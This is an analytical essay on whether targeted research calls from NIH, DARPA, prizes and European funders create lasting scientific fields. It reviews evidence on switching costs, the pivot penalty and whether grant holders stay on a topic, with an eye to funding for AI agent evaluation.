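# Do Targeted Research Solicitations Build Lasting Scientific Fields? Evidence from NIH, DARPA and Prizes, Applied to AI Agent Evaluation

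## What a targeted solicitation is, and what would count as a lasting field

A targeted solicitation is a funder's public call for research that names the topic and sets money aside for it. An open call is a standing competition in which researchers choose their own topics and compete with all other applicants that season. Most large public funders use both. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of research, receives most of its applications through open calls and uses targeted ones to steer a smaller share of its money. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky technology for the US military, mostly funds programs on topics it chooses. Since 2023, several funders have issued calls for research on how to measure AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a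 command line.

Funders who issue such calls often want the researchers they attract to produce papers and also to form a community that lasts after the funding ends. People have long disagreed about whether funders should try to steer science this way.

Sampat's *Taking Stock*, a history of the arguments over NIH, traces the dispute over planning research to 1945. Vannevar Bush, who had run US wartime research, argued that basic research is hard to plan and that government should pay universities to do it with little political direction. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia wanted planning from the top, applied as well as basic work, and accountability to elected officials. Supporters of planning could point to a wartime committee that set medical priorities with the military and helped to deliver mass-produced penicillin and malaria treatments. Bush replied that many such advances drew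 on basic research from before the war. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran NIH's first grants program, agreed with Bush, writing in 1946 that in wartime "promising bypaths often had to be by-passed."

Disease advocates later made a case closer to Kilgore's. Around 1970, the health campaigner Mary Lasker and others were so frustrated by NIH's inability to target specific problems that they tried to split the National Cancer Institute off from it. After AIDS and breast cancer groups won research money in the 1980s and 1990s, other groups lobbied Congress for targeted calls on their own diseases, arguing that a review process run by scientists would not otherwise take health needs into account. NIH, however, now plans to limit highly specific calls in 2026 and describes applications on topics researchers choose themselves as "a proven, efficient model."

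Much of this dispute is about whether scientists would have taken up the neglected topic without targeted funding, and whether those paid to work on it stay. Most of the evidence Sampat reviews addresses other questions. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) compared NIH grants from targeted calls with other grants and found no systematic difference in how often they led to patents. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) estimated that about half of the additional private patents resulting from NIH funding are for diseases outside the funding institute's main area, which supports Van Slyke's point about bypaths. But patent counts don't measure whether a research community formed. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) is more relevant, estimating that it takes a substantial amount of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly.

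### From announcement to payment

An NIH request for applications (RFA) begins in one of the agency's 27 institutes and centers. Staff told Myers they issue RFAs for two main reasons. The first is to fill "portfolio gaps," areas in which NIH has no active grants. Thomas Insel, as director of the National Institute of Mental Health, likewise spoke of using RFAs to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected." The second is to respond to Congress, whose yearly spending bills regularly come with requests for research on particular topics. Staff tend to broaden these requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for Zika research, and the call that covered a Zika vaccine also invited work on many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria.

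The institute then publishes a notice, which must state the scientific area, the estimated sum, the expected number of awards and the due date (NIH, *Types of Notices of Funding Opportunities (NOFOs)*). There is usually only one due date, and the institute usually convenes the review panel itself (NIH, *Understand Funding Opportunities*). The panel scores the applications for merit, an advisory council makes recommendations, and the institute's director decides which to fund. Before that decision, staff check the budget, conflicts of interest, overlap with other grants and the balance of the institute's portfolio (NIH, 2026). They may also ask promising applicants for final paperwork, called "just-in-time" information. NIH then issues a Notice of Award, which the recipient accepts by drawing on the money (NIH, *Award*). UC Davis Health's *Grants Process Overview* places the award stage seven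 to ten months after submission.

An applicant who loses cannot resubmit to the same RFA but can revise the proposal and submit it to the open competition. A winner can apply for continued funding when the first grant ends.

Program announcements and NIH's "highlighted topics" resemble RFAs, but most are not targeted solicitations. A program announcement advertises an institute's interest in a topic, usually without reserving money for it, and highlighted topics are not funding opportunities. The exception is the program announcement with set-aside funds. NIH staff confirmed to Myers that these work exactly as RFAs do, and Myers counted the two together.

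NIH's open call runs through "parent announcements," broad notices that let researchers propose their own ideas. NIH generally reviews applications in three cycles a year. A panel organized by kind of science scores each application against others in that science. The application also goes to an institute, usually organized by disease, where it competes for money with everything else the institute received. Rejected applicants may revise and resubmit. Until recently, about half of the institutes used a "payline," a cutoff score that determined which applications they funded. NIH (2025) announced a unified funding strategy that took effect with the January 2026 council round. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of biological societies, reported that the strategy eliminates paylines and gives directors and program staff more freedom to weigh strategic priorities. This makes NIH's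 open call a little more like a targeted one, but studies that use it as a baseline rely on data from before the change.

The open competition accepts applications every few months, whereas an RFA usually has a single due date and a set sum to award. Some of the winners may already work on the topic. An institute that wants a lasting field will probably have to repeat the RFA or rely on the open competition to fund the work afterward.

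DARPA gives much more of the work to one person, a program manager hired for a few years, often from a university, a company or another part of government. The manager proposes a goal that current technology cannot meet and has to persuade the agency's leadership to fund it. DARPA then publishes a solicitation with the goal, the phases of work and, typically, numerical targets for each phase. It often holds a meeting where possible bidders look for partners, and teams usually send short abstracts before full proposals. Government reviewers judge each proposal against published criteria, and the manager recommends a set that together covers the problem. Contracting officers negotiate an agreement with each team, and DARPA funds the work in stages. A team that misses its targets can lose funding for the next stage, and the program's end is planned from the start.

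The sponsor of an inducement prize pays only after judges find that a competitor has passed a test. It announces the goal, the purse, the deadline and the test in advance. Competitors find their own money, choose their own methods and bear the loss if they fail. In 1714, the British Parliament promised up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. The sponsor does not have to judge who is likely to succeed, so people without a record in the subject can enter. The drawback for field-building is that the prize does not cover doctoral students' salaries during the work, so any research community that forms needs other funding from the start. Prizes and DARPA programs overlap, since DARPA has run prize contests too.

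### Four tests of a lasting field

A lasting field is a research community that keeps recruiting, publishing and finding support after the founding money has ended. Four tests make that definition something one can check:

1. *Researchers stay after their grant.* People who held the founding grants still work on the topic several years later. The delay matters, because papers from a grant keep appearing after the last payment.
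2. *New people enter without the founding money.* A student whom the founding grant pays does not count. The same student does count on taking the topic to a new post and supporting it from elsewhere.
3. *The field has institutions of its own.* These include journals or conferences, review panels that know the subject, academic posts and training programs.
4. *More than one source pays.* When an institute's own open call takes over from its RFA, the topic has shown that it can compete without a reserved sum. That is progress, but one agency's budget can still end the work, so a full pass needs a payer whom the founder does not control.

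The tests resemble a definition that Snodin and Megan Kinniment used in a study of ten technology fields, including fusion power, RNA vaccines and quantum computing. They called a field self-sustaining when it could attract money and expertise without relying on a small group of people or funders. Its core elements were diverse funding, many groups regularly seeking that funding, and a shared identity. One of their cases shows why the number of funders should be a separate test. By 2010, research on growing meat from cells had a published roadmap and wide press attention, but the Dutch government, a major funder for many years, had recently cut its support, and they judged that the field could still have faded. By 2013, the field had start-ups and a reported 30 or so laboratories, and they counted it as self-sustaining.

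Eight of the ten fields reached that point, after a median of 18 years from the first deliberate work on the technology and a range of 5 to 63 years. These numbers are rough because one person judged both the year of establishment and the conditions leading up to it for any given field, usually after ten to twenty hours of research, and because the sample favors large fields. Still, an NIH research grant typically runs for no more than five years, so a funder who evaluates the results when the grants end will usually be too early to see whether a field has become established.

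A topic can pass some of the tests and fail others. Grant holders may stay for decades while nobody new joins them, or a conference may outlive the research that led to it. All four tests measure persistence, not worth. Bush told Congress in 1963 that enough money would "inevitably support the trivial and mediocre," and a mediocre field can recruit, publish and win grants. A call can also succeed without creating a lasting field. If the funder wanted a vaccine and got one, the researchers may reasonably move on to other work.

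### Grant-chasing

Grant-chasing means entering a topic for the money, and it takes two forms. In relabeling, researchers describe their existing work in the vocabulary of the call and change nothing else, which adds no research to the topic beyond what they would have done anyway. In a temporary detour, they do new work on the topic, which may produce good papers, but they return to their previous work when the grant ends.

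Nearly everyone who answers a call wants the money, so grant-chasers have to be identified by what they worked on before, during and after the grant. A researcher who came for the grant and was still working on the topic ten years later helped to build the field.

That record is usually read with topic similarity, a score of how close a researcher's publications are to a call or to their own earlier work. Myers used an algorithm that gives two documents a high score when they often use the same rare terms. A detour should be easy to see in such scores, as a move toward the call followed by a move back. Relabeling is harder to detect because it changes the words that the score counts, so a proposal in borrowed vocabulary looks like a real change of direction. Papers published after the award are better evidence than proposals, and the methods and data in those papers are better still. Software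 that works from vocabulary can also mistake a word's meaning. When Myers ran the National Library of Medicine's indexing program on the abstract of *The Elasticity of Science*, it filed the paper under "Elasticity," which in the library's scheme is a mechanical property of materials.

Concern about relabeling dates back almost to the start of NIH's grants. Critics feared that institutes named after diseases would push scientists to present basic research as applied work. Sampat recounts that a committee under Stanhope Bayne-Jones answered in 1958 that investigators did not have to "angle" or "slant" research to win support. An RFA gives applicants a stronger reason to slant their research because it has a defined scope.

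### Separating the call from the trend

If the number of papers on a topic doubles in the five years after a call, the call may have caused the growth. The funder may also have noticed that the topic was already growing and funded it, in which case the papers would have come anyway. This selection problem affects almost every success story that funders tell.

Quantum computing, for example, was not yet self-sustaining in 1993, according to Snodin. Shor's algorithm then showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, and by 1996 parts of the US government had begun to organize workshops and call for proposals. Anyone who counted papers from the date of those calls would credit them with growth that the algorithm had already started.

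Growth after a solicitation can also understate its effect. If an institute issues an RFA because scientists have been avoiding a topic, the topic would probably have stayed neglected without the call. Myers found reasons to suspect both biases at NIH. Hegde and Sampat (2015) had shown that lobbying by disease groups, which shapes Congress's requests, tends to follow scientific opportunity as well as the burden of disease, so the requests may favor topics that already attract scientists. The staff's search for portfolio gaps, by contrast, points toward neglected topics. Evidence about a solicitation's effect should therefore include how the funder chose the topic.

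Selection bias also affects the evidence on researchers and on the history of fields. Panels choose strong applicants, who would have published a lot without the award. Fields that survived are easier for historians to find. Snodin and Kinniment struggled to find data on fields that started and then stalled, and only two of the ten fields they studied had failed to become self-sustaining.

The most common remedy is a matched comparison. The analyst pairs each funded researcher with one who had a similar career stage, publication record and subject before the award, but who had no such grant or a different kind of grant. The later difference between the two groups is the estimate of the funding's effect. In a well-known case that Sampat describes, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that supports people for long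 periods and lets them change course, with similar scientists on NIH grants. The Hughes investigators produced more novel and more highly cited papers, and also more flops.

Matching can pair scientists only on what the records show, so it cannot distinguish a scientist who already planned to move into a topic from one who did not. Comparing applicants who only just won with those who only just lost is a stronger design, but it needs the scores of rejected applications, which NIH has released only to select researchers. The end of paylines will also make the line between winners and losers harder to find in future data.

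What a study can measure also depends on its comparison group. Comparing RFA winners with unfunded researchers estimates the effect of having a grant, while comparing them with winners of open grants estimates what naming the topic added. Neither comparison captures newcomers who never held the original grants, or the journals and jobs that grow up around the field. Measuring those requires comparing a topic that had a call with one that was growing just as fast but had none.

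## What it costs to draw scientists to a new topic

A call adds research to a topic only if researchers spend time on it that they would have spent on something else. Researchers who move usually lose money, equipment, skill or reputation, and this loss is called a switching cost. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers measured switching costs by looking at which scientists applied to NIH's RFAs and which did not.

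A new topic may require different equipment, and a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. It may also require new knowledge, because long specialization shapes which ideas occur to scientists and how well they can judge them. Scientists' preferences about their work and the people around them also affect whether they switch. Myers estimates the combined effect of these factors, so a funder can use the result to gauge how strong the resistance is, but not to choose between paying for a microscope and paying for a year of retraining.

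Some of the resistance may come from people already working on the topic. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that scientists from neighboring fields move into an area after the untimely death of a scientist there. Myers interprets this as the removal of a barrier, either competition or a gatekeeper. Their study relied on publications, so it captured only successful moves. Grant applications also include failed attempts.

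### Scoring the distance

Myers's topic-similarity scores come from an algorithm that Lin and Wilbur (2007) developed to find related articles in PubMed, the database of biomedical papers. It estimates how likely a reader who is interested in one document is to be interested in another. In simple form, the similarity of documents *a* and *b* is

$$\text{Sim}(a,b)=\sum_j w_{j,a}\times w_{j,b}, \qquad w_{j,x}=\lambda_{j,x}\times\sqrt{1/f_j}$$

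The sum runs over all the terms *j* that the documents might contain. *f* is how often a term occurs in the whole literature, and λ depends on how many times it occurs in the document. Lin and Wilbur tuned λ until the scores agreed with human judgments of which papers were alike. Multiplying the two weights combines the square roots into 1/*f*, so a shared term that is a hundred times rarer adds a hundred times as much to the score, other things equal. Sharing the word "patients" therefore adds almost nothing to two papers' score compared with sharing "flavivirus".

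Myers scored each scientist's earlier papers against the text of each RFA. For scientists who applied, Myers also scored those papers against the proposal they submitted. The two scores did not match one for one, presumably because an applicant can write a proposal that falls between the RFA and their earlier work. A given percentage increase in the first score was associated with a fixed increase in the second. Myers used that relationship to estimate how far the scientists who did not apply would have had to move from their earlier work if they had applied.

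### The decision to apply

If scientists could change topics at no cost, they would enter whichever competition offered the best return, reducing everyone's chances there until all competitions paid equally well. If RFAs continue to pay more than open calls, something must be keeping scientists out, and the size of the gap measures that barrier: *c*₁ − *c*₂ = *E*[*w*₁] − *E*[*w*₂], where *c* is the cost of entering a competition, *E*[*w*] is the expected award, and the subscripts 1 and 2 denote RFAs and open calls.

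The main estimate applies the same reasoning to individual decisions. A scientist's payoff from applying is the expected award minus the cost of entry. The award depends on the money set aside (the purse), how many rivals apply, and how well the scientist fits the call. The cost also depends on fit. Myers estimated how the chance of applying varies with the purse, the expected number of rivals, and the scientist's similarity to the call, after allowing for other features of the call and for scientists who apply to everything. The ratio between the effects of purse and similarity is the "elasticity" in the paper's title, which measures how much a given amount of money changes a scientist's direction.

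Rivals are the awkward part, since the data show who applied but not how many competitors each scientist expected. Using the actual number would mislead. A call that is attractive for some reason missing from the data draws many people at once, and the crowd would then look like a cause of applying. Myers dealt with this in four steps, following a method from Bajari and colleagues (2010):

1. Estimate how the chance of applying depends on the purse, the call's other features and similarity, leaving rivals out.
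2. Use that estimate to predict each scientist's chance of applying to each call.
3. For each scientist, add up the predicted chances of everyone else, which gives the number of rivals that a well-informed applicant would expect.
4. Estimate the decision again with expected rivals included.

This works only if one scientist's similarity to a call affects another's decision solely by making the first a likelier rival.

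The data cover 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, or a little over 140 calls for about 140,000 potential applicants. The average chance that a given scientist applied to a given call was 0.055%, which works out to about 77 applicants per call.

Similarity to the call and a larger purse both raised a scientist's chance of applying, but similarity had a much larger effect. Myers compared the two in standard deviations, which measure how widely a quantity varies around its average. When he scored each scientist by the closest match among their papers from the last five years, being one standard deviation closer to the call raised the chance of applying by 0.175 percentage points, while a purse one standard deviation larger raised it by 0.041 points. The effect of similarity was about four times as large in that version, and three to six times as large in the others on the same scale,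 which used the best, average or median match among all of a scientist's past papers. Leaving expected rivals out of the estimate reduces the estimated effect of money by a little under half, because larger purses attract more rivals, and rivals discourage scientists from applying.

Scientists require about a fourfold increase in expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. Myers's 2018 working paper also expresses this as an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no dollar figure, only "a substantial amount of funding in expectation."

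Similarity also matters mostly for the few scientists whose work is closest to the call. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity has roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th does. A scientist at the 80th percentile is closer to the call than four out of five potential applicants but is still very unlikely to apply.

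I would expect some of this to be plain inattention.

The model assumes that every scientist sees every call, so a virologist who never heard of an RFA on the microbiome counts as having seen it and chosen not to apply. Better advertising might therefore attract scientists at a lower cost than the estimate implies. The model also leaves out how switching topics affects a scientist's later prospects, on the grounds that RFAs seldom recur and the open competition is always available. That is reasonable for a single call, but the estimate may not apply to a funder that credibly promises to keep funding a topic.

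Award sizes provide a rougher check. Among winners in the same research area and year, Myers found that first-year awards from RFAs were about 9% larger than those from open calls. Among scientists who had won both kinds, the gap was about 22%. This premium measures the cost of changing topic only if scientists are otherwise indifferent between RFAs and open calls. If they also dislike the single due date, for example, part of the premium compensates them for that, and the cost of changing topic is lower than the premium suggests.

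### How far one standard deviation is

Myers illustrated the unit with a real paper from 2016, a trial of Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys, and asked what its authors would do next if they behaved like typical NIH applicants. Three published papers stand in for the possible next projects:

| Distance from the Zika vaccine trial | Example of a next project |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation closer than average | A trial of a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys |
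| Average | A DNA vaccine for simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV), also in rhesus monkeys |
| One standard deviation further than average | A new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses |

It takes the fourfold increase in funding, in expectation, to make up for doing the SIV project instead of the dengue one. Both are vaccine studies in the same species of monkey, and most outsiders would not notice the change of direction. Even the furthest of the three projects is in virology. The same exercise with an economics paper on the advantages of size in drug discovery gives a similar result, since all three of its next projects are about research and development in the pharmaceutical industry.

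The standard deviation is such a small unit because it measures the spread of proposals that NIH applicants actually wrote, and nearly all of those stayed close to the applicants' usual topics. The fourfold figure is a poor guide to what it would cost to turn a virologist into a neuroscientist, because hardly anyone in the data tried such a large change.

Many scientists can still move at once when the new topic is close to their own. While Zika was spreading, the virologist Vincent Racaniello wrote in *The Zika Effect* that he was "amazed" at how many colleagues had started to work on it. The first reason he gave was that the virus had become medically important within the past year. Zika was close to what virologists already studied, and the outbreak gave them a motive that no funder had to pay for.

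### More research without long moves

A call can increase research on its topic without drawing scientists far from their current work, because it needs few applicants. Of the 140,000 potential applicants, the 1% closest to the topic are 1,400 scientists, and the average call drew about 77 applications from the whole pool. An institute can therefore fill an RFA several times over with scientists who already work on similar topics.

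A second study in the 2017 dissertation from which the article grew followed research topics instead of scientists. It found that topics targeted by RFAs saw about 10% more science proposed and funded, with more publications per dollar. The appendix to the published article describes a comparison of this type. It uses the National Library of Medicine's subject headings, a standard dictionary of biomedical topics, and compares headings that appeared in an RFA with headings that did not. Myers dropped any heading that appeared in more than one RFA, so that repeated calls would not blur the result, and adjusted for how broad each heading was, since "neoplasms" will attract more papers than one rare leukemia.

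Several things could produce a 10% rise even if scientists stay close to their existing research. A microbiologist with two ideas may submit the one that fits the call. Reserved money may fund proposals near the topic that would have narrowly lost in the open competition. Some of the rise could also come from relabeling, because software assigns the headings based on the words in an abstract.

In the published article, Myers concluded that the extra cost of targeted research "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursue targeted grants. The 2018 version was more neutral, describing the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as "quite similar" at current levels.

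The productivity estimates compare about 4,900 RFA applications with about 29,500 open ones. To separate the effect of the grant from the quality of the applicant, Myers used each application's distance from the funding line, which affects whether it is funded. The two kinds of grant had similar effects on the quality of the journals that applicants later published in. In the most demanding version of the estimate, winning either kind raised the average journal's impact factor, a measure of how often its articles are cited, by about 7%. The difference between the two kinds was not statistically significant in any version.

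The raw averages only faintly support the idea that RFAs attract stronger scientists. Before applying, RFA applicants and open applicants had published almost the same number of papers as first or last author, about 17 each. Reviewers gave the RFA proposals slightly worse scores, though different panels did the scoring. After the decision, RFA applicants published modestly more such papers, about 10.3 compared with 9.0 for open applicants. How much of that output was on the topic the funder had paid for is a separate question.

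### The pivot penalty

A scientist who moves to a distant topic may still be at a disadvantage after the grant arrives. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured this for millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the mix of journals it cited with the mix the same author had cited in recent earlier work. A score near zero means the author drew on the same journals as before, and a score near one means almost no overlap. They then checked how often papers at each distance became hits, defined as papers in the top 5% of their field and year by citations.

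The further scientists moved from their earlier work, the less often their papers were hits. About 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with about 2.2% of those with the largest and the 5% expected by chance. This decline held across fields, career stages and funding contexts, and has grown steeper over five decades. Large pivots also led to publication less often.

Hill and colleagues also found substantial penalties when outside events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, pushed or pulled scientists into new areas. They studied these cases because scientists may otherwise pivot when their old work is going badly, and the penalty would then reflect who moves rather than the effect of moving.

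Their measure has weaknesses that matter especially for new fields. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised its data and broad applicability but thought it under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain the penalty instead, and questioned using journals as a proxy for fields. These last two concerns apply to people who found new fields. A paper that opens a topic may be cited late, once others work on the topic, and will probably cite a scattered set of journals because the topic has none of its own yet. The penalty could therefore be overstated for the few people a field-building funder most wants to reward.

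For most people who answer a call, the penalty is probably small because they stay close to their earlier work. A virologist who moves from dengue to SIV still cites much the same journals and would barely count as having pivoted. The penalty falls on the rare applicant from a distant discipline, who after a few years of funding has to compete for the next grant with a weaker citation record. The scientists Myers studied may have taken this into account when they stayed away.

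A funder might try to offset the risk with longer grants. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, described hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms to a nationally representative sample of academic researchers and asked how each grant would change their research strategy. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. An extra year or two of funding seems to make little difference to assistant professors whose jobs depend on their output over the next few years. Because the grants were hypothetical, the answers are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

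### Students

Myers's estimates cover who applies, an early step in forming a field and perhaps not the most important one. The similarity score compares a scientist's past papers with the call, so the analysis cannot include students who have not yet published. If fields grow mainly by training new people, the reluctance of established scientists is weak evidence about whether a call will work.

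*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) covers all 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at one large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the program. Many of these changes were small, such as from electrical engineering to computer science, but 17% of all applications involved a larger-than-average pivot. The paper measures the size of a pivot from the text of about ten million abstracts, a different scale from Myers's, so the two sets of numbers can't be converted into each other.

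Changing fields at this stage had a small effect on admission. After adjusting for grades, test scores, research experience and demographics, Xiang and colleagues found that an average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, about the same as losing 0.06 points of undergraduate grade average on a four-point scale. The effect after enrollment was larger, with students who had made an average pivot graduating at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time. Their early publications and citations were no worse than those of other students, and they were no more likely to produce exceptional work. The study covers one university, and students who chose to pivot may differ from others in ways not captured in the records.

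These applicants had no laboratory to re-equip and little reputation to lose, yet they still faced a penalty. Some of the penalty for switching topics must therefore come from missing training or from evaluators' doubts about an unfamiliar candidate. A funder can help with both, for example by paying for courses or an extra year of study.

An RFA reaches these people only indirectly. The grant goes to a professor, who hires students, who may write their first papers on the new topic and have no earlier topic to return to. A call could therefore start a field even if none of the professors it funded moved further than from dengue to SIV. It could also fail, if the professors return to their old work when the money ends and take their students with them. To find out which happens, someone would have to follow the students of RFA winners and of comparable open-call winners for about a decade.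 RFA applicants themselves are, if anything, less likely to be new investigators. In Myers's productivity sample, people whom NIH classed as new investigators submitted 19.5% of RFA applications and 25.9% of open ones.

Newcomers may still find it easier to enter a topic that already has a few established researchers to vouch for them. Xiang and colleagues found that a recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the target field reduced the admissions penalty by about three quarters. The result was statistically significant under two of their three measures of distance, but not under the main one.

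## What funded researchers do during and after a targeted grant

Researchers who win a targeted grant generally publish on the funder's topic while the money lasts. Five studies of funders in Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Sweden and the United States have tracked grant holders' publications to find out whether the grant itself shifted their research and whether the shift lasted. Their findings differ on how far a targeted grant moves researchers toward the topic, and none shows that the grant itself kept them on it for long after the funding ended.

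### Moving toward the topic and back

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 recipients of grants from two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for biotechnology and biology. Some had won thematic grants, the British name for targeted ones, and the rest had won grants in open calls. In the doctoral dissertation *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, which contains an earlier version of the study, Madsen (2021) counted 900 thematic grants and 9,575 open ones.

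Some of the thematic grants involved fairly mild steering. The biology council's grants counted as thematic if they addressed one of its broad priorities, such as antimicrobial resistance, and reviewers treated relevance to that priority as one factor in their assessment. An NIH RFA steers applicants more strongly.

Madsen assigned each paper to one of 868 topics, using a map that groups about 20 million papers by their citations to one another. Each researcher's papers then went into three sets: those from before the grant, those the grant produced, and later ones that did not come from it. For any two sets, the similarity score is

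$$S(P,Q)=\frac{\sum_i P_i\,Q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i Q_i^2}}$$

where *P* and *Q* are the shares of the researcher's papers that fall in topic *i* in each set. A score of 1 means the same mix of topics, and 0 means no topic in common. The average scores were:

| Papers compared | Thematic grants | Open grants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grant and from the grant | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Before the grant and after it | 0.74 | 0.75 |
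| From the grant and after it | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Thematic grant holders moved further from their earlier work during the grant than open grant holders did, and then both groups went most of the way back. The pattern held when Madsen matched the groups on citations, number of earlier papers, career length, discipline, council, and grant size and type. In the matched sample of 5,184 grants, the gap between the groups shrank by about three quarters, from 0.084 during the grant to 0.021 afterward. A second statistical model, better suited to scores that cluster at 0 and 1, gave smaller gaps of 0.055 and 0.015, and the 0.015 gap could easily be zero.

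Matching reduced the combined imbalance between the two groups only from 0.975 to 0.915, on a scale where 1 means no overlap, although some individual traits, such as career length, came much closer. The topic map also ends in 2017, which leaves only a few years of later papers for the more recent grants.

A more basic problem is that the papers from a grant cover only a narrow part of a researcher's work. If someone's earlier papers are split evenly between two topics and all the papers from the grant are on one of them, the score is 0.71, although the researcher has entered no new topic. This helps to explain why even open grant holders, who chose their own subject, scored only 0.66. Similarly, a professor who ran the funded project alongside the laboratory's usual work would appear in these figures to leave that work and go back to it, even though it never stopped.

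The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* compares everything published by holders of targeted and open grants from the Research Council of Norway and the Swiss National Science Foundation. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus. But the researchers' whole output changed gradually and by about as much as that of open grant holders, with no clear evidence of an extra shift from targeted funding.

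In 2025, Brady, Traag and colleagues presented this work as *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, with added data from Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation. The dataset then included more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programs and more than 80,000 from 70 open ones. For each topic, they compared how likely a grant holder was to publish on it before and after the award. They then compared the change among targeted grant holders with the change among open grant holders. This guards against attributing a wider trend to a targeted call, at least where the trend affected both groups.

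The British and RoRI results are compatible, since in both the grant paid for papers on the topic while most of the professor's other work continued as before. A funder who evaluates a program by the papers that acknowledge its grants will therefore overestimate how much the laboratories' research changed.

Myers found a similar pattern at NIH. According to Mancuso and Broström's (2023) summary, RFA winners at first published work closer to the call's topic than rejected applicants did, but the difference disappeared after about five years. NIH grants usually last about that long, so the winners seem to have drifted away from the topic at about the time their funding ended.

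### When the losers move as far as the winners

The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research publishes two or three targeted calls a year, on subjects such as cybersecurity, infection biology and materials for energy. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) uses the foundation's records of its 21 calls from 2011 to 2018, including rejected applications. Mancuso and Broström found that applicants moved toward the topic of the call more than similar scientists who had not applied, and that rejected applicants moved about as far as winners.

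According to Mancuso and Broström's 2023 working paper, the foundation received 1,234 applications and funded only 152, or about one in eight. For each call, Mancuso and Broström also assembled a pool of potential applicants, meaning scientists who worked in Sweden and had recently published in the same subject areas. The median pool had about 6,100 people.

They scored each scientist's papers against the text of the call using latent semantic analysis, which condenses the vocabulary of many documents into a smaller number of themes, here 200, so two texts can score as similar without using exactly the same words. They averaged the scores for each year, from five years before the call to five years after, and smoothed the averages over three-year periods. Then they matched applicants with non-applicants on career length, publication record and other traits, and on how close their papers had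 been to the call in each of the previous five years.

Mancuso and Broström distinguished two ways a call could change what people work on. A *funding effect* comes from the money and from the promises a winner makes to the funder. An *application effect* comes from preparing the proposal, and it reaches everyone who applies. They estimated three differences, in standard deviations of similarity to the call:

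- Applicants moved 0.123 further toward the call than non-applicants.
- Rejected applicants moved 0.116 further than non-applicants.
- Winners moved 0.016 *less* than rejected applicants, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

These shifts are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 would take a scientist from the middle of the pool to about the 55th percentile. The third result is also uncertain, because a sample of 152 winners could easily miss a modest funding effect.

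Mancuso and Broström found that winners did not publish significantly more than rejected applicants. This makes it less likely that winners' average stayed unchanged because they wrote more papers both on the topic and on everything else. There were signs that younger male winners moved away from the topic relative to rejected applicants. That result was only weakly significant in one part of the estimate and came from a search through many subgroups, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

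One possibility is that writing the application changes people. Applicants read up on the topic, find collaborators and work out an idea in detail, and after a rejection they may pursue that idea with other money or on a smaller scale. Ayoubi and colleagues (2019), whose work Mancuso and Broström build on, found something similar among 775 applicants to a Swiss program for interdisciplinary research. Applicants went on to publish more, and in journals with higher impact factors, whether or not they had won.

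In that case, comparing winners with losers hides most of the call's effect, because the call affected both groups. If everyone moved by the same amount, about seven eighths of the movement in the Swedish data occurred among people the foundation did not fund. A funder who believed this would put more effort into wording and publicizing a call, and into attracting serious proposals, than into monitoring grants. Mancuso and Broström suggest that funders might relax their control over grantees, and compare a targeted call to a prize, which can also motivate people who do not win it.

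That advice depends on rejected applicants finding money elsewhere, including in open calls, as Mancuso and Broström expect them to. A Swedish materials scientist probably can, but someone who applies to the only funder in a neglected area may have to drop the idea. The effect on rejected applicants would probably shrink if the funder cut the purse to save money, since Myers found that a larger purse draws more applicants.

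The other possibility is that the applicants were already moving toward the topic. A scientist who has started work on a topic is more likely to answer a call on it than one who has not, and that scientist's papers would have moved toward the topic even without the call. In that case, the call would not have changed what anyone worked on, and the foundation would have paid some applicants for work they were going to do anyway.

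Mancuso and Broström's matching rules out part of this, since applicants and non-applicants had published work equally close to the topic and their earlier trends were parallel. But matching can't detect unpublished work. Mancuso and Broström think this is a limited problem for targeted calls, because applicants can't choose the subject to suit a project they have already begun. The problem looks larger given that the average call drew only about 59 applications from a pool of several thousand scientists. If about one in a hundred of those scientists had already started on the topic, they could account for all the applications.

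The timing of the papers doesn't settle the matter either. Papers from a new idea should take a couple of years to appear, while papers from work already under way should appear almost at once. The gap between applicants and non-applicants levelled off from the third year, which is consistent with both explanations, and the three-year smoothing blurs the early years, when the two should look different. In the published version, the two authors say they do not claim to have fully separated the effect of the call from the selection of the people who answered it.

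A funder could test whether a call changes what researchers study or attracts those already moving toward the topic. It could notify a random half of the eligible departments of the call, then compare what all the departments published, including those where nobody applied. If the notified half moved further toward the topic, the call changed what people studied, but if both halves moved equally, the applicants were going there anyway.

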